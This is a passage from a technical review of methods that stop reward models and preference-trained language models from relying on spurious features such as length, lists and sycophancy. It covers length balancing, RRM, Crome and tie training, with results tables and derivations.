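*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from past experience which state variables affect the reward, and uses the others to generate counterfactual transitions. Its aim is again efficiency. It would face the same problem if used against spurious correlations, because a variable that always accompanies success can look like a cause of it.

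### Images and text

A camera image has no separate entries for the cube's colour and its position. Swapping a block of pixels between two images might cut an arm in half or leave a shadow without an object. A single image also does not show how fast anything is moving. Pitis and colleagues left learning from pixels to future work.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot dataset in which all demonstrations with a banana come from the left camera and show a yellow tablecloth, while all those with a watermelon come from the right camera and show no tablecloth. Exchanging the fruit would be simple if each scene were stored as a list of factors, but with images it requires redrawing the scene from the correct angle.

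Images are easier to edit when the changed feature has no physical effect. Pitis and colleagues count changes of texture, lighting and camera position as a form of CoDA, because a designer knows that these don't affect how objects move. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) pairs clean robot images with altered ones. The altered images differ in features such as lighting, shadows and nearby distracting objects, but the expert's action remains correct. *Pose6DAug* (2026) swaps the object itself in images from several cameras to produce training data for objects that are hard to grasp. The grasp may then have to change too, so the edit has to account for the object's shape and position.

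Text is even harder to divide into factors. The sentences in an answer refer to one another, so a paragraph moved into another answer may contradict the surrounding text or change what that text means. There is also no equivalent of the 10 cm rule for deciding when two parts of an answer are independent. An editor has to rewrite the whole answer, and a person or a model has to judge the result again because no formula gives its reward.

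## Counterfactual preference pairs for reward models

Engineers can also try to remove a spurious feature from a reward model by changing its preference pairs. The usual target is length, because people tend to choose the longer response.

### Balancing preference pairs by length

The simplest remedy is to balance the preference data. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open questions. They grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected answer, in steps of ten tokens (word pieces), and made the distribution symmetric so that length alone no longer predicts the choice. For example, if 50 pairs have a chosen answer that is 40 to 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, another 50 have a chosen answer 40 to 50 tokens shorter.

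They compared this with two changes to the model. ODIN, an earlier method, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and discards the length output after training. Their own method, ALBM, keeps both outputs and learns from each prompt how much length should count. All figures except the correlation are percentages:

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation between score and length | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
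|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing hurts performance on prompts that call for long answers, but their error rates are weak evidence for this because they sorted the pairs by which answer people chose, not by what the prompt asked for. Any model that stops favouring long answers will make more errors where the longer answer won. The drop in overall accuracy is more informative. The ordinary model's figures imply that the longer answer won about 59% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer one would be about as accurate as the balanced model. Balancing removed the reliance on length, but also information that was useful on this test set.

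Balancing lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 54.2% on technical questions from StackExchange but made almost no difference on multi-turn conversations. A policy trained with the balanced reward model also wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred this policy's answers in 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, and the ordinary policy's answers in 45%.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain why observed choices are often not enough to correct such a bias. Separating the effects of two features requires data with every combination of them. Complete answers are rarely short, so few pairs show whether people wanted the completeness or the length. The best length may also depend on the task, since a summary should usually be more concise than a piece of creative writing. They recommend collecting data by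 intervention, creating responses with the missing combinations.

### Pairing responses with other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) create new combinations of existing prompts and responses without writing new text. They assume that preferences depend on how well a response meets the needs of its prompt and on its artifacts, which are features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. A response moved to another prompt keeps its artifacts but doesn't answer the new prompt.

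For each training example, their method takes the prompt, its two responses and the four responses from two other examples picked at random. Six responses make 15 pairs, one of which is the original. The labels of the other 14 follow from two rules:

- If only one response belongs to the prompt, it wins, even if people had rejected it in the original pair. This gives eight pairs.
- If neither response belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie. This gives six pairs.

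Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list. In the eight ranked pairs, the winner is the prompt's chosen response four times and its rejected response four times, so 40% of winners contain a list. The losers are an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses from other prompts, so 40% of them also contain a list, and lists no longer help predict the winner. But in the original pair, the winner is still more likely to contain a list, so across all nine ranked pairs, 42% of winners and 38% of losers contain one.

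To shift the balance further, Liu and colleagues train an ordinary reward model and keep only the new pairs where its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 0.5 for a tie. An artifact often misleads the model on these pairs, so they play much the same role as the error set in Just Train Twice. Liu and colleagues applied the filter to about 4.9 million pairs, half of the new ones, and added the roughly 1.7 million that passed to the 700,000 originals. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but lengths were nearly balanced in the combined data.

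The new labels do not rule out a shortcut, although Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these data removes any causal effect of artifacts on the preference. Suppose a reward model gives every off-topic response a score of 0 and every on-topic response a score of 1 plus its length. These scores agree with all 14 new labels, because on-topic responses always beat off-topic ones and off-topic ones always tie. Yet the model still ranks two on-topic responses by length alone. A network may not learn this rule, because it would have to count length only when the response is relevant. If the score instead adds relevance and length, the ties push the weight on length towards zero for all responses.

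The experiments suggest the second possibility is closer to what happens. Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the harder chat prompts and by 5 points on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which have objective answers.

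They then tested the reward models in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. In the second test, the reward model labelled pairs for DPO. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a statistical correction for length. The last two columns give the average response length in characters.

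| Policy | Corrected, ordinary | Corrected, RRM | Uncorrected, ordinary | Uncorrected, RRM | Length, ordinary | Length, RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The uncorrected win rates rose by only two to five points, though the responses were 29% to 42% shorter. Much of the corrected gain seems to come from length alone, since ODIN, which targets only length, reached 48.3% in the DPO test. The ties hardly mattered here, since the corrected win rate after DPO was 51.7% without them.

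Liu and colleagues also tested an artifact other than length. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data, then added it at random to some of the candidates in best-of-N selection. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than the RRM did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that pairing responses with other prompts is effective.

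### Editing one quality at a time

A response only has to be relevant to beat an off-topic one, so a reward model learns little from RRM's new pairs about what makes one relevant answer better than another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds pairs of relevant answers meant to differ in a single quality. Crome uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, to decide which qualities matter for a prompt and to edit the responses.

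One of their examples is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response has a table with greenhouse gases and land use, explains how each warms the planet, and notes that there are other causes. The rejected response has a similar table with less explanation and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that isn't there. Crome processes the example as follows:

1. The language model lists the attributes that determine quality. Here they are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
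2. It makes the chosen response worse in one attribute at a time. The accuracy edit states that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter. The format edit turns the table into running text, and the conciseness edit pads the response with repetition. The unedited response should win against each of these versions.
3. It improves the rejected response in one attribute at a time. The accuracy edit adds that the gases trap heat. The edited version should win against the unedited one.
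4. The method attaches a pair of responses, original or edited, to an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie.
5. An ordinary reward model scores every new pair, and Crome keeps those where its probability is more than 0.2 away from the target.
6. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

The table works through the last steps for five pairs. The unrelated prompt and the probabilities are invented:

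| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Target for A | Ordinary model's probability for A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Chosen | Chosen, with false explanations | 1 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Global warming | Chosen | Chosen, as running text | 1 | 0.95 | Discard |
| Global warming | Chosen | Chosen, with padding | 1 | 0.45 | Keep |
| Global warming | Rejected, with heat-trapping added | Rejected | 1 | 0.90 | Discard |
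| How to sharpen a knife | Rejected, with heat-trapping added | Rejected | 0.5 | 0.75 | Keep |

The last two rows pair the same two responses with different questions. Response A includes an added explanation that makes it more accurate but also longer. When the question is about global warming, A should be preferred because of the explanation. When the question is about knives, the explanation is useless, so the pair is labeled a tie. A model that still prefers A is probably responding to its length or style, and the tie label trains it not to.

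Srivastava and colleagues started from about 60,000 preference pairs in a public dataset called UltraFeedback. Five attributes and two responses give ten edits for each pair, and they added about one tie per pair. After filtering, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size. If $\Delta$ is the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and the better response comes first in every ranked pair, the training loss is

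$$-\sum_{\text{ranked pairs}} \log \sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in their experiments. (They print the tie term with the opposite sign, which would push the scores apart.) A tie costs least, 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and 1.13 when they differ by two points. The next section covers the theory of training on ties.

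### What the edits change

Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem about ideal edits. If an edit changes one quality and leaves every spurious feature unchanged, the spurious features cancel out when the model compares the two versions. The difference in reward can then come only from the edited quality and its combinations with other features. In their idealized model, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so having many unknown ones adds little error.

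Real edits are less precise. In the global-warming example, the conciseness edit makes the response much longer, and the clarity edit makes it less complete by deleting the explanation of how the gases cause warming. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features can change along with the edited quality, and they use ties partly to correct for this. Every version of Crome trained with ties outperformed a version trained only on ranked edits.

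They also tried making ties by editing. One approach paraphrased a response, and another rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's quality while keeping its own style. Either edit can accidentally change the quality, which makes the tie label wrong. Attaching an unrelated prompt avoids that risk because it leaves the responses unchanged. It gave the best results on RewardBench, but the quality-matched rewrites did best on a separate test of robustness to rewording.

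The attribute lists can also include features that look spurious elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as typical spurious features, but Gemini listed format and conciseness as qualities in this example, which is reasonable because the user asked for a table. Deciding case by case also addresses the complaint by Bu and colleagues that length should count for some prompts and not for others. But Crome then depends on the language model correctly identifying when format or length matters. If the model wrongly lists a feature as a quality, the edits will train the reward model to rely on it.

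### Results on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on the same preference data. A pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts the winner, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each separately. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in percent:

| Base model | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
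| Gemma-2-9B | Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome has the highest average in every row, mainly because of its safety and reasoning scores. With the pairwise 9B model, it scored 87.1% on safety, compared with 74.7% for RRM, and 94.4% on reasoning, compared with 87.3%. It did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons and on the harder chat prompts in three.

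To test robustness, they used reWordBench, which changes the wording or layout of RewardBench examples while mostly preserving their meaning. Some changes paraphrase the text or put spaces around punctuation. Another adds the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code. The benchmark was not public, so they rebuilt it from its description. With Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Type | Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
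|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | UltraFeedback, held out | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Pairwise | reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | UltraFeedback, held out | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Crome loses about half a point on data from its training source and gains eight to thirteen points over ordinary training on the altered examples. Part of that gain comes from its higher accuracy on RewardBench. For the pairwise models, accuracy dropped from RewardBench to reWordBench by about 21 points with ordinary training, 18 with RRM and 15 with Crome. For the Bradley-Terry models, the drops were about 18, 18 and 16 points, so RRM improved accuracy on both benchmarks without narrowing the gap.

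Crome may also benefit from information its edits take from Gemini about which statements are true and which answers are safe, while RRM only rearranges existing responses. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same language model's judgments, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the counterfactual structure of the pairs.

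For best-of-N selection, GPT-4 compared the responses that the reward models had picked. With four candidates, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. There were fewer ties with more candidates, but Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties throughout. Crome's results against RRM were nearly identical, which suggests that RRM had little advantage over ordinary training in this test. Liu and colleagues reported large gains for RRM, but they used different training data and corrected for length.

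The reward models differed less in best-of-N selection on harmful prompts. With two candidates, the selected response was harmful about 32% of the time under all three. With 32 candidates, it was harmful 42.1% of the time with ordinary training, 41.7% with RRM and 39.4% with Crome, while the rate of refusing harmless prompts stayed at about 6%. Selecting from more candidates therefore made responses less safe under every reward model, though less so under Crome.

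### Training against five named biases

RRM and Crome don't require a list of spurious features, whereas Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) name five in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They studied four reward models trained on the Skywork data, which is also the source of the preference pairs that Wang and colleagues reweighted with Patterning.

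For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote responses to 100 prompts to make the feature stronger. Rewriting can introduce other changes, such as a more formal tone, so GPT-4o rewrote each result again to remove the added feature. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels out some of these side effects. Three people judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often a reward model preferred the version with the stronger feature (skew) and how often it disagreed with most of the judges (miscalibration). The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer that version, which need not be 0% or 50%.

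On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The training data explain some of the biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe one way such a preference could mislead a model. Medical experts may ask specialized questions and like technical answers, and a model trained without information about who is asking may learn to favor technical answers for everyone.

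To counter a bias toward a feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preference label unchanged. Fine-tuning on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones cut the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

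The improvement was uneven. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The original models already preferred lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often, and the new pairs lowered both rates further.

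This follows from how the pairs were built. The added feature is always in the losing response, so the pairs teach the reward model that the feature is bad, whereas ties would teach it that the feature doesn't matter. If 1,000 pairs differ in list structure and the response with the list wins 655 of them, adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would remove the correlation. Adding more would make lists predict the worse response. The method has no rule for stopping at that balance, and no single stopping point would suit every prompt, because some answers are clearer as lists.

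The increase for sycophancy may not be a failure, because miscalibration is measured against the human majority's preference, and a developer may want a reward model to penalize flattery more than people do. Both increases are also small, equivalent to four or five pairs in a set of 100.

### What each method has to name

The methods require different knowledge in advance:

| Method | Quality attributes | Spurious features | Other requirements |
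|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | None | Length | Enough pairs in which the shorter response won |
| RRM | None | None | Prompts different enough that a response to one does not answer another |
| Crome | A list for each prompt, written by a language model | None | A model that can edit one quality at a time |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | None | Five, each assumed to be bad | A model that can detect and add each feature |

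Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, also create counterfactual pairs but name only length, which they try to separate from the quality of the content. Another approach leaves the data alone and edits the trained model. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of matched good and flawed responses to find directions in a reward model's internal activations that correspond to chosen flaws. If $w$ is the weight vector of the final layer and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the edited weights are

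$$w' = w - UU^\top w,$$

so the score no longer responds to activity in those directions. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. Across eight reward models, the edit improved robustness more than fine-tuning did, but like the training against five biases, it needs examples of the flaws it is meant to remove.

RRM needs the least knowledge, but it can only correct features that a response keeps when paired with another prompt. A long answer about global warming is still long when paired with a question about knives. An answer that agrees with the user's opinion on modern art does not agree with anything in the knife question, so a tie on that question cannot teach a reward model to ignore agreement. Crome's ties have the same limitation. Crome's edits could still reduce sycophancy if the language model listed a quality such as objectivity, but someone would have to check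 that it did so for prompts where users express an opinion.

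## Training on ties between equally good responses

RRM and Crome use ties as one of several components. Moya and colleagues study ties on their own, in a method they call tie training. They take pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, pick the winner of each pair at random, and add the pairs to the ordinary preference data. They based the method on their analysis of how a policy trained with DPO can learn to favour a feature such as length, even from unlimited data with correct labels.

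### The DPO loss

DPO starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before preference training. It treats the change in a response's log-probability as that response's reward,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss on one preference pair is then

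$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l),$$

where $m$ is the winner's lead over the loser. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the policy has to move away from the reference to produce a given lead.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real language model, so Moya and colleagues analyse a log-linear policy. Each response has a fixed list of core features $\phi_c$ and spurious features $\phi_s$, and its probability is proportional to

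$$e^{\theta_c \cdot \phi_c + \theta_s \cdot \phi_s}.$$

Training can change only the weights. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the changes from the reference weights, and $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ are the winner's features minus the loser's, the lead becomes

$$m = \beta\,(w_c \cdot \Delta_c + w_s \cdot \Delta_s).$$

As with a linear reward model, training is now logistic regression, and ideally it would leave $w_s$ at zero.

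### Two sources of spurious weight

Moya and colleagues assume that the leads stay small, which lets them replace the loss with a simpler curve. Up to a constant, it is

$$-\log \sigma(m) \approx \tfrac{1}{8}(m-2)^2.$$

Under this approximation, training pushes every winner toward the same lead of 2 points, however much better it was than the loser. A score based on quality alone can't do that, because it gives clear winners a larger lead than narrow ones, so training also gives some weight to any other feature that helps even out the leads.

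With one core and one spurious feature, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{a\,\mu_s - c\,\mu_c}{ab - c^2},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences between winner and loser in the core and the spurious feature, $a$ and $b$ are the averages of the squared differences, and $c$ is the average of the two differences multiplied together. The term $a\mu_s$ comes from the mean difference: if winners are longer on average, length gets weight. The term $-c\mu_c$ comes from the correlation between the two differences, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. When $c$ is positive, winners tend to be longest where their quality already gives them a large lead, so leakage lowers the weight on length.

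For an invented example, suppose annotators always choose the better response. Half of the pairs are close, with a quality difference of 1, and half are clear, with a difference of 3. The two responses always differ in length by one unit. Then $\mu_c = 2$, $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, and the result depends on how often the longer response wins:

| Longer one wins, close pairs | Longer one wins, clear pairs | $\mu_s$ | $c$ | Points per unit of quality, $\beta w_c$ | Points per unit of length, $\beta w_s$ |
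|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.86 | −0.52 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the top row, only the mean difference has an effect. In the second row, only leakage does, and the policy learns to favor shorter responses even though the longer response wins exactly half of the time. With 75% in both columns, a unit of length is worth a third of a unit of quality, so the policy would favor a longer response that is slightly worse. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not change these averages.

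In the bottom row the two terms cancel, and length gets no weight even though the longer response wins 70% of the pairs. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning that they are zero only when the averages balance exactly. But the averages balance whenever the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality, as it is when the features follow a joint normal distribution and the labels depend on quality alone. The exact DPO loss has a broader exception. If annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to the core features, logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the core weights and gives the spurious features zero weight.

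The annotators in the table don't follow that model, because they never make a mistake, even on close pairs. Here the exact loss has no finite minimum. The weights keep growing during training, and their direction approaches the max-margin solution, which ignores length in all four rows. The leads in the 75% row also range from 0.5 to 2.5, where the approximation is rough. The theory therefore describes a policy that training has moved only a moderate distance from its reference. This is often the case in practice, and length starts to gain weight at the first training step whenever $\mu_s$ is positive.

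One of their simulations fits this interpretation. It used 10,000 pairs whose labels came from a Bradley-Terry model that depended only on the core features. The spurious weights rose above the predicted value, then fell slowly, and were still above it after 15,000 steps.

A spurious weight does no harm until the feature's relationship to quality changes. In this example, if the longer response won 25% of the pairs after deployment instead of 75%, the better response's average lead would fall from 1.63 to 1.38. Moya and colleagues prove that only part of the performance loss after such a change shrinks as the training data grow.

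### The effect of a random winner

In an ideal tie, both responses have the same core features, so $\Delta_c = 0$ and training on the pair does not change $w_c$. The responses differ only in their spurious features, and this difference, $d$, gives one response a lead of $m = \beta w_s \cdot d$.

Take a tie in which one response is a unit longer, and the policy from the 75% row. The longer response leads by 0.25 points, which corresponds to a 56% chance of winning. If the random label favours it, the loss pushes the length weight up with a strength of 0.44, because the policy had half expected that result. If the label favours the shorter response, the loss pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.56. On average, the gradient for the spurious weights is

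$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d,$$

and training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which reduces the lead. At $m = 0$ the gradient is zero, so the effect stops by itself. The counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which the added feature always belongs to the loser, have no such stopping point.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs are strict, meaning that one response is really better, and the rest are ties. In the two-feature formula, ties change only $b$, which becomes

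$$b + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,t,$$

where $t$ is the average squared difference in length within the ties. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, so the weight on length always shrinks and never changes sign. With as many ties as strict pairs, and ties that differ by one unit of length, it falls from 0.25 to 0.11. With ties that differ by two units, it falls to 0.04. The weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78 or 0.79, because quality now has to supply more of the lead.

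### The theorem for many features

With several spurious features, Moya and colleagues prove that ties cannot increase the average squared contribution of those features to the leads on ordinary pairs, and that they reduce it if they vary the features that matter. The proof assumes small leads, ties that match exactly in their core features, and random winners. It also needs a stability condition, which requires that adding ties does not strengthen the combined effect of the mean differences and the leakage. If the spurious features have an average squared difference of $\lambda_0$ each in the strict pairs and $\sigma^2$ each in the ties, and vary independently of one another, the spurious weights shrink at least by the factor

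$$\frac{\alpha \lambda_0}{\alpha \lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

With 30% ties and $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$, that leaves at most 32% of the original weight.

The weight on a single feature can rise even when the total falls. Suppose long responses also tend to have more headings, and the two features are equally predictive, with a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for quality. Many ties that differ only in length would remove the weight on length, but the weight on headings would grow by half, because the model would use headings to make some of the predictions it had based on length. Ties that vary in many ways at once avoid this. In their companion post, the researchers say the method's main attraction is that nobody has to name or measure a spurious feature, as long as some of the tied responses happen to differ in it.

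### Experiments from linear models to hotels

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on log-linear models with five core and five spurious features, using 8,000 training pairs and ties with $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$. As they increased the share of ties from zero to a half, the spurious weights shrank by about the predicted factor, which is one sixth when half the pairs are ties. However, according to their description of the data, the labels of the strict pairs depended partly on the spurious features, so a policy that gave those features some weight was fitting the labels correctly. The experiment therefore confirms the formula for ties, but it is not evidence that correct labels lead to spurious weights.

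They then passed the features through a random nonlinear function, so that no single input was purely core or purely spurious, and trained a small neural network on the result. The test data reversed the spurious correlation. When trained on strict pairs alone, the network was about 25% accurate, and the companion post reports that accuracy stayed there as the number of pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties made little visible difference in small datasets, where most of the error came from having too few examples. The network does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so its unchanging 25% accuracy is better evidence than the theorem is that more data will not solve the problem.

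The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating were among the core features. The descriptions also included spurious details such as the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, and in training these agreed almost perfectly with the hotel's true value. For the ties, Moya and colleagues paired hotels of nearly equal value whose spurious details differed as much as possible. The table gives accuracy in percent:

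| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Strict pairs and ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The ties were added to the full set of strict pairs, so part of the gain could come from more training. That is less likely given a comparison in the companion post, where adding the same number of ties with little contrast in the spurious details gave 77% under the reversed correlation, ten points less. The share of ties in the data is less clear, because the post puts it at 30% while the paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.3, which would mean 70% ties in the notation of its theory.

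It is also odd that the model trained with ties did better when the spurious details were reversed than when they were uninformative, since a model that still relied on them in the old direction should do the opposite. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have changed the model in a way the linear theory does not describe.

All three experiments used synthetic data because researchers can rarely separate core from spurious features in real preference data. Moya and colleagues call evaluation on natural preferences an important next step.

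### Selecting the most useful ties

Training on a tie between two responses that the policy already scores equally does not change the policy. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the ties that would change it most. To make each candidate tie, they take the preferred response from a pair with a clear preference, replace its spurious features, and pair the altered version with the original.

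Their measure of spurious reliance is

$$E = \text{average of } (w_s \cdot \Delta_s)^2$$

over ordinary preference pairs. They compute how much $E$ would fall if tie $j$ were added with a small weight, which is an influence estimate like those in D3M, applied to an example not yet in the data. For a log-linear policy trained on $N$ strict pairs, it is

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\nabla E \cdot K^{-1} d_j .$$

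The factor $\tanh(m_j/2)$ measures how strongly the tie affects the weights, and the rest of the expression measures whether it moves them in a useful direction. The matrix $K$ describes how strongly the strict pairs constrain the spurious weights once the core weights have adjusted.

When length is the only spurious feature, every tie helps, and ties between responses with a larger difference in length help far more. In the 75% row of the earlier example, a tie between responses that differ by four units of length has about fifteen times the influence of one between responses that differ by one unit. With several spurious features, $A_j$ can be negative, for example when a tie shifts weight from length to headings. Moya and colleagues checked the formula by adding single ties to a log-linear model and retraining it. The predicted direction was right for 99.8% of the ties, including every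 tie predicted to do harm.

To a first approximation, the influences of separate ties add up, so the best set consists of the ties with the highest $A_j$. This overestimates the combined influence of similar ties, because training on one reduces the lead in the other.

Calculating $A_j$ for a neural network takes a lot of computation, and $E$ requires knowing the spurious features. The researchers replaced $E$ with the average squared lead on a separate set of ties, where any lead should be spurious, and estimated the curvature from a sample of strict pairs. They also proposed ranking ties by the size of the reward margin $|m_j|$, which takes much less computation and uses only the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference give to each response. They proved that if the differences within the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary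 pairs, a tie with a larger margin has a larger expected influence, and no other rule that uses only the margins does better on average.

They compared both rules with random selection on data where the spurious correlation was reversed. One of the language-model tasks was again choosing hotels. In the other, a safe response should always win, but it also usually contained more emojis in training. The table shows how many ties gave at least about the same accuracy:

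| Task | Ties with the largest margins | Random ties |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama, emojis | 500 | 750 |

The full influence calculation needed about as many ties as the margin rule in the log-linear model and the small network. The two rules also gave similar results on hotels, but the margin rule did better on emojis. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random ties. The approximations needed for neural networks seem to cancel any advantage the influence estimate has in theory.

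The margin rule depends heavily on having real ties. If one response in a supposed tie is actually better, a good policy should prefer it by a large margin, and the rule would pick that pair before the real ties. Just Train Twice has much the same weakness when it repeats mislabelled examples. In these experiments, the researchers constructed the ties themselves and could keep the core features nearly fixed. They leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

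### Responses that only look equal

In the online discussion of the companion post, one reader questioned whether labellers could find true ties. Suppose a quick check of a response has a correlation of 0.8 with its true quality, and a slow, careful check has a correlation of 0.95 but shares most of the quick check's mistakes. If the preference labels come from quick checks, the policy learns to do well on quick checks. The best available ties are then pairs that look equal after a careful check, but nobody can confirm that their true quality is equal.

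Elliott Thornley, one of the researchers behind tie training, agreed. He replied that ties cannot take a policy beyond the best judgement people can obtain, but they would still reduce the weight it puts on features that win approval only in a quick check, and on any other spurious features that differ between the responses. He describes the method as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, not for a misspecified reward.

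The companion post argues that labelling ties at random, which can't favour either response, is safer than training on people's judgements of which response is slightly better, even if people can check pairs that carefully. A small bias toward length or flattery is most likely to decide the judgement when two responses are nearly equal, so the preferred responses would tend to have more of the spurious feature.

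Random labels do not remove bias in how the pairs were chosen, though. Suppose the careful judge still values a unit of length at a tenth of a unit of quality. This judge will rate two responses as equal when one is a unit longer and the other is better by a tenth of a unit. Training on many such pairs pushes the lead in them toward zero, which it reaches when the policy values length as much as the judge does. The policy from the 75% row, which started at a third, would move toward a tenth and stop there.

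## Upweighting situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy

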